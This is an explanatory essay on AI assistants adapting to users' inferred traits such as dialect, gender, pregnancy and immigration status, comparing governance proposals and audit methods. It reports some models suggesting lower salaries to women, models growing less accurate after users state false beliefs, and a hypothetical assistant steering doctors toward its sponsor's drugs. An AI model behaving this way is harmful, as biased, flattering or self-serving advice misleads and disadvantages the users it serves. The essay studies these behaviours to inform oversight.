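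Even in a well-run organization, members can disagree about how an assistant should treat them. In *Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025), Basoah, Chechelnitsky and colleagues gave 498 speakers of African American English suggestions from an assistant that wrote either in their dialect or in standard American English. On average, participants trusted and relied on the standard version more. A provider that adapted to dialect out of respect would have displeased many of the people it meant to please, but a ban on adapting would disappoint the speakers who like it.

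Summaries of public input can hide this kind of disagreement. Hitzig and colleagues reduced participants' criteria for each request to about four that were popular and compatible, and they warn that the result often reflects dominant perspectives. For a question about polygyny in rural Senegal, the shortened list left out both a criterion that ruled out religious commentary unless the user asked for it and one that called for relevant Islamic context.

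Members of a group who disagree about an assistant's style can still agree about harm. Few women would defend an assistant that suggests a lower salary to women than to equally qualified men, whatever they think of being addressed as women. A group's representatives can therefore speak with more authority about unequal advice than about tone, which each member could choose through a setting. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) go further in *Positive Alignment* and argue for letting communities customize AI systems. That could work if users pick a community's version for themselves, since an assistant that assigned them to one would first have to guess their identity.

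The woman asking about salary belongs to at least two groups, and her interests may be overlooked even if both are consulted. A women's organization might test the assistant with different names and pronouns in perfect English, while a migrants' organization might test it with messages that omit articles and don't mention gender. Neither would detect worse treatment that occurs only when both cues are present.

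### Does taking part mean revealing the trait?

To consult gay users or people with a chronic illness, a company seems to need to know who they are, which they may want to keep private. An organization that represents them can avoid much of this problem by consulting its own members and giving the company only their conclusions. Members can also write test messages in their own words, which the organization submits without names.

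Anthis and colleagues tested a method with 746 people in which an AI agent interviewed each participant, then argued for that person under an alias in a written discussion with other agents. Because the agent does the writing, it can hide a person's dialect or status from other participants. Most people preferred to join the discussion themselves, but they preferred being represented by an agent to giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone. Participants saw the single-AI method as less fair than direct discussion, and using agents closed 82% of that gap.

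An agent may need information about a person's illness to argue well for them, so the illness could be kept private from the other participants but not from whoever runs the agent. People who are good at giving instructions could also gain an advantage, because in simulations agents had more influence when instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative.

If no one records traits, it is hard to check that the right people took part. An old survey method offers a partial answer. Each participant secretly tosses a coin, says "yes" on tails, and on heads answers truthfully whether they have the trait. If 55% say yes, the estimated share with the trait is

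(0.55 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 10%

Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is true, but this also makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 participants, the real share could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 16%. The method can therefore show that a panel has left out a large group, but not a small one.

### Advice, a veto or a role in audits

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) asks who takes part in shaping an AI system, at what stage, in which decisions, and how their input affects the outcome. In both company exercises, a broad public advised on general behaviour, and the company decided what to do with the advice. Advice is easy to arrange and can catch a bad assumption before release, but a provider can ignore it. If providers had to publish their reasons for rejecting advice, outsiders could at least judge those reasons.

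A veto would give a group real power, and vetoes have worked where the group holds something companies need. In 2018, Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected more than 300 hours of recorded speech in ten days to build speech recognition for the Māori language. It has kept control of the recordings, which it licenses only for uses that benefit Māori. Speakers of African American English lack this control because companies can already collect their dialect from the web.

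A legal veto could make up for that, but it would be hard to limit. If 20 groups could each block a change to an assistant, and each had an independent 5% chance of objecting, they would block about 64% of changes (1 − 0.95²⁰). A group could also veto something that some members want, such as restaurant suggestions that take their religion into account. A veto is easier to justify for a separate classifier built to detect a group's dialect, since members can't opt out of being classified and few would miss the classifier.

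In an audit, members of an affected group would help decide what to test and which differences count as harm. They know which phrases people really use, and Tonneau and colleagues found that the choice of cue can reverse a result. They may also recognize a condescending answer that a general reviewer would approve. They can work with invented messages, so the provider doesn't have to share any user's data.

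US housing law offers a precedent. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), a Black woman had asked about apartments only to test whether the company would lie to her about vacancies. The Supreme Court held that she could sue under the Fair Housing Act even though she never intended to rent an apartment. No comparable right clearly protects someone who tests an assistant's salary advice, and a provider could close the account of anyone who sends it thousands of paired messages. Groups would need guaranteed access, money to pay their testers, and a regulator willing to act on what they find. They would also have to keep some test messages secret, or a provider could train its model to pass the test without closing the gap elsewhere.

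## What ways of dividing the decision have been proposed?

Several researchers have proposed dividing the decision among parties because providers can retrain a model, users know who they are, and affected groups can notice harms that no single member would see. Most were writing about personalization in general, so their proposals would have to be extended somewhat to cover a guess about identity that the user never sees.

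### Freedom within limits

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) proposed three tiers in *Personalisation within bounds*. The top tier covers answers that are very likely to be illegal, such as threats of violence, which the provider must block whatever a developer or user wants. In the middle tier, the provider or developer can add restrictions and requirements, such as having the assistant present several views on a contested topic. Users decide the rest in the bottom tier, and lower tiers cannot override higher ones.

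One argument for letting users decide is that people legitimately disagree about how an assistant should talk and which values it should reflect, so a single model can't suit them all. A model already reflects the preferences of whoever rates its training data. Kirk and colleagues point out that companies typically relied on ratings from fewer than 100 workers, mostly in the United States, and that in one project about 20 people supplied 80% of the data. Users who could choose for themselves would not have to accept the preferences of such a small group.

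OpenAI's chain of command is structured similarly, except that OpenAI writes the top level itself. Kirk and colleagues admit that they have no principle for sorting content into tiers, beyond putting what is already illegal at the top. They also assume that companies will act in good faith or that regulation will make them.

Another problem is that the tiers sort answers by type. A provider that checked answers one at a time would never block a suggestion of $95,000, even if a man would have received a higher figure.

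### Sorting behaviours by their effects

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) sorts what an assistant might change into three groups. The assistant can freely adapt style, tone, length, format and the level of expertise it assumes. Value-laden or emotionally charged subjects, sensitive content and vulnerable users call for safeguards, including transparency and a way for users to contest what the system has learned. The assistant must treat facts, safety-critical information and anything that harms other people the same way for everyone. Companies would document these boundaries, and users could see, correct and delete their profiles.

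Gârbacea's position paper, published in June, objects to training models on averaged preferences. If 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, a model trained on the average gives everyone direct answers. Since tone mainly affects the person reading, Gârbacea sees no reason to impose the majority's taste on the rest. A false medical claim is different because it can hurt people other than the user who asked.

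This test seems to let an assistant freely adapt salary advice, since a low figure mainly affects the user. But Gârbacea also writes that content that could harm users must stay the same for everyone, which would rule out suggesting lower salaries to some users. The scheme needs this wider rule because discrimination usually hurts the person who receives the answer.

Even with the wider rule, style and substance are hard to separate, because a simpler explanation might leave out the suggestion to negotiate a signing bonus.

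### The norms of the setting

*Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) sets out the theory behind contextual integrity, an idea that also appears in OpenAI's Model Spec. Under this theory, anyone who gathers or passes on personal information must respect the norms of the setting it came from. Privacy in this sense doesn't require secrecy, since it is appropriate for patients to tell doctors intimate things.

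Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes each flow of information by its sender, recipient, subject, type and terms. Suppose a patient tells her doctor in confidence that she is pregnant, and the doctor tells the patient's employer. The subject and type of information are the same in both conversations, but the sender, recipient and terms have changed, and the disclosure to the employer breaks the norms of health care.

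The theory gives individual consent a smaller role than most privacy law does. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, Nissenbaum (2011) argues that people can't understand all the relevant facts when they accept a company's terms, so substantive norms should limit what the company may do. This argument applies even more strongly to guesses about a user that nobody can list in advance.

Contextual integrity still requires someone to say what the norms are. For a new technology, that person finds the most similar familiar setting, then asks whether any departure from its norms serves that setting's purposes or wider moral and political values. In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, Diamantis predicts that this method would favour companies in court, because they have more money and experience for open-ended arguments. A provider might compare its assistant to a salesperson who sizes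 up each customer, while the user compares it to a careers adviser. Diamantis doesn't claim that any rival theory would do better.

Another difficulty, Nissenbaum argues, is that norms about raw data may not be enough to govern what a company infers from it, and some data, such as mouse clicks, seem to have no meaning that a norm could apply to. A missing "the" in a user's message seems similar, since hardly anyone has a view about who may learn that they leave out articles.

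In the salary case, the information also doesn't go anywhere improper. The user shows her reference letter to an adviser, who uses it to answer her. To object to the lower figure, we have to appeal to the purpose of career advice, which is to help the candidate. The five features of the flow add little to that objection.

### Three questions for designers

In *Implicit Personalization in Language Models*, Jin, Heil and colleagues (2024) use the question "What colour is a football?" to show how spelling can change an answer. A model might say "brown" to someone who writes "color" and "black and white" to someone who writes "colour".

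They suggest that designers ask questions about each trait and use, one from each of three schools of moral philosophy. Under consequentialism, which judges actions by their results, designers ask whether the adapted answer does more good than a general one, for whom and over what period. Under deontology, which is about duties, they ask whether using the trait would break a law. Under contractualism, which bases morality on rules people could agree on, they ask whether people accept the practice after a community-wide discussion, and whether users know about it and have been able to consent.

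This framework has the advantage of also counting a missing adaptation as a failure. A model could fail by ignoring sex when explaining a haemoglobin result, or by using sex to set a lower salary. The lower salary does badly on all three questions because it doesn't help the user, may be illegal and has nobody's consent.

The framework gives less guidance when its questions lead to different answers. In one of the researchers' tests, a user stated a false belief, such as that the earth is flat, and then asked about something else, such as whether vaccines cause autism. Six of the eight models were 7 to 9.5 percentage points less accurate than when the user had stated a true belief. Such answers might please the user but harm other people later. Jin and colleagues recommend judging case by case, which in practice leaves the designers to weigh these effects and decide whose discussion counts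 as community-wide.

### Could competition settle it?

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, study whether competing providers could serve users well even if none of them shares the users' goals. For example, a drug company's assistant might steer doctors towards its own products, but doctors can choose another assistant.

The researchers model this as a game. Each provider commits to a conversation rule, meaning a way of responding to whatever a user writes, and can offer a different rule to each user. Users see the rules offered to them, choose a provider, have the conversation and act on it. The result depends on a condition called Weak Market Alignment:

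provider j's payoff ≈ Σᵢ λⱼᵢFⱼᵢ + a constant

user i's payoff ≈ Σⱼ wⱼᵢFⱼᵢ + a constant

Here Fⱼᵢ measures how much provider j likes what user i ends up doing, and the weights λ and w can't be negative. A provider's payoff is a sum of parts, one for each user, and a user's payoff is a mixture of the parts that concern her.

Suppose one careers assistant earns its money from recruiters and benefits when candidates accept offers, while another takes a share of the candidate's pay and benefits when that pay is high. A candidate seeking salary advice cares equally about getting the job and being paid well. Poor advice scores 0.8 for acceptance and 0.2 for pay, so its value to her is the average, 0.5. Better advice scores 0.7 for both, so its value is 0.7. The recruiter-funded assistant benefits more from giving the poor advice, but its rival gains by offering the better advice, and she switches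 to the rival.

The proof works the same way. If a user's payoff can rise, at least one of its parts must rise too, so some provider has a reason to make her a better offer. So in any equilibrium, where no provider can gain by changing only its own rules, each user does about as well as she would with a perfectly aligned provider that had only the information the competing providers share. The condition fails if every provider earns its money from recruiters, because then no provider gains from raising her pay.

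Personalization matters because it lets a provider improve its offer to one user without changing what it tells anyone else. Collina and colleagues also construct a market where each provider must treat all users identically. Each provider would like to inform one user but cares more about keeping another ignorant, so no user gets useful information.

The researchers tested the condition on US opinion surveys, treating demographic groups as the users and language models as the providers. Mixtures of several models matched the groups' answers better than the best single model did. Some groups were harder to match, with errors 5% to 20% above the average for their category. The models weren't competing in this test, and a model that matches a group's survey answers may still give its members bad advice.

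### When users can't judge the offers

Collina and colleagues assume that each user knows how well every assistant would serve her. She doesn't have to know what an assistant has guessed about her, as long as she can judge the results. They argue that companies take a long time to train new models, so users have time to try several assistants and learn which one helps most.

That is plausible for a programmer, whose code either runs or fails. Someone who negotiates a salary every few years gets hardly any feedback. If three assistants suggest $92,000, $97,000 and $104,000, the highest figure might be the best advice or might lose her the offer.

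Competition also can't remove a gap that no provider has noticed. In the model, providers choose their rules deliberately, but nobody seems to have chosen the salary gap. Born and colleagues tested four models, and all of them favoured men, so switching could have narrowed the gap but not closed it. If testers regularly published the gap for each assistant, users could compare assistants and providers would have a reason to improve. Users would also need to see the recommended salaries, since a model with a small gap might suggest low pay to everyone.

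The argument for personalization also depends on the provider knowing which user it is serving. If it only guesses, some users will get an offer meant for someone else. Collina and colleagues show that a provider offering everyone the same model could instead ask users who they are in the first message and respond accordingly. If providers do better when their users do better, and one extra message adds little burden, this works nearly as well as personalization, and users have no reason to lie. But the calculation leaves out any harm from revealing the answer, which could be serious for someone with an uncertain immigration status.

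### Four cases

The salary seeker's case is unusual because the guess does her no good. In three other cases, a guess could help or harm the user.

A user who writes "colour" asks what a football looks like, and the assistant describes a black-and-white ball because it takes the user to be British. But Canadians also write "colour", and a Canadian football is brown. Mentioning both balls would take one sentence. A wrong guess matters more when a user asks for help with an essay and writes "tryna", which suggests African American English.

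Another user has asked about morning nausea and soft cheese, and now wants a painkiller for a headache. Some common painkillers can harm a fetus, so guessing that she is pregnant might prevent an injury. But the guess could also lead to ads for prams, or reach the employer who manages her account.

A third user asks whether hospitals report patients to immigration authorities, then mentions an employer withholding wages. An assistant that guesses this person has no residence permit could recommend a lawyer before it suggests going to the police. But if the provider stores the guess, the authorities might obtain it through a court order, and a correct guess would then endanger the user more than a wrong one.

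| Proposal | Who decides | Salary | Regional spelling | Possible pregnancy | Possible irregular status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Lawmakers, then companies, then users | Company, unless the law forbids the gap | User, within company limits | User, within company limits | User, within limits set by law and company |
| Gârbacea | Companies draw boundaries; users control profiles | Same figure for all, if harm to the user counts | User; wording can adapt | Same safety advice for all; user controls other uses | User, with safeguards |
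| Nissenbaum | Whoever interprets the setting's norms | Depends on the purpose of career advice | Fine within the answer | Fine for health advice, not for an employer | Fine for legal help, not for the authorities |
| Jin and colleagues | Designers, guided by law and public discussion | No adaptation | Adaptation, if it helps | Adaptation, with consent | Depends on whose benefit counts |
| Collina and colleagues | Users, by choosing an assistant | User, if she can compare advice | User, fairly easily | User, if she can compare advice | User, but a leak is irreversible |

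The proposals largely agree about spelling, but less so about pregnancy. Gârbacea's scheme favours giving everyone the same safety advice, so the assistant could say which painkillers to avoid in pregnancy without guessing whether the user is pregnant. This protects a user who hasn't told anyone yet. But an assistant that added every warning relevant to somebody would bury the important ones. That is a reason to prefer an adapted answer if the user has agreed to it, which the questions from Jin and colleagues would allow.

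The proposals differ most over immigration status. A legal limit on companies does little to reassure someone who fears the authorities, and the GDPR's list of sensitive data doesn't include immigration status, though Colorado's rules protect inferences about citizenship. User control is also risky, because correcting the assistant's guess can disclose the user's status. If designers rely on public discussion, a majority might approve of sharing the guess with the authorities, and people without papers could hardly take part safely.

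Contextual integrity offers the clearest protection, since people seeking legal help expect confidentiality. A government could argue that enforcing immigration law serves a wider public purpose. The government would also have the money and courtroom experience that Diamantis worries about.

*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) suggests choosing a procedure based on what makes a case difficult. Safety, legal and privacy limits come first. If the model lacks information, it should ask, hold back or refer the matter to someone else. If the people affected disagree about values, it may need to present several positions or leave the question to a participatory process. Under this approach, the assistant would ask the user with the headache whether she might be pregnant, and the public would debate what companies may do with guesses about immigration status.

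An assistant would have to recognize which kind of difficulty it faces, and current models may not be good at this. In a pilot that tested four models on 91 invented prompts, the researchers judged that only 13.7% of answers fully handled the difficulty.

### What could outsiders check?

Suppose a careers app suggests lower salaries to women. The cause could be the provider's model, the developer's instructions or the user's stored memories. An auditor could send the model alone pairs of messages that differ only in the user's apparent gender, then repeat the test with the developer's instructions added, and again with memories from an invented user. If the salary gap grows from $2,000 to $6,000 and then $9,000, the instructions added $4,000 and the memories $3,000. Adding them in a different order might give different shares, because the parts can interact, but the test would still show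 whom to question first. The auditor would need access to the developer's instructions and to the model without them.

The tiers proposed by Kirk and colleagues would need this kind of test, and each company would need to publish what it puts in each tier. The researchers warn that oversight gets harder when a model keeps adapting to each user, so an auditor would have to test accounts with long histories as well as new ones.

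Gârbacea calls for independent audits, regular checks across demographic groups and documented boundaries. This scheme may be the easiest to check, because an auditor can test whether the figures, facts and warnings stay the same when the wording varies.

The most useful evidence about contextual integrity would be a log of where information goes. An entry might record that the assistant's memory sent "probably pregnant" to the advertising system without the user's agreement. An auditor could compare the entries with a list of permitted flows, but someone independent of the company should write that list. The log would not include guesses that exist only in the model's activations.

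Jin and colleagues offer the most detailed statistical test for paired messages. Suppose the man gets the higher salary in all ten pairs. If gender made no difference, each gap would be equally likely to favour either person, and only 2 of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns would be this one-sided, a probability of about 0.2%.

Comparing three groups takes three such tests, so the researchers lower their threshold for a significant result from 5% to about 1.7%. Their findings show why outsiders need the full results as well as the conclusion. They had seven models write essays from 518 prompts in standard, African American and second-language English. They reported a significant difference in quality for only one model, but six had at least one difference that met their stated threshold.

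They also propose a public benchmark to which anyone could contribute test cases. The benchmark could show that an assistant's answers differ between users, but not whether the difference is acceptable, so designers would also have to publish their answers to the three ethical questions.

For competition to work, testers would have to publish results by group in a form that ordinary users can compare. Providers should also disclose who pays them, because the argument for competition depends on providers wanting different things.

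Some checks could put users at risk. If a log shows that an assistant guessed someone's immigration status, the authorities could demand it. An auditor could instead use invented accounts to test whether such a guess carries over to a later chat or reaches another system, so the provider wouldn't have to keep a record of real users' status.
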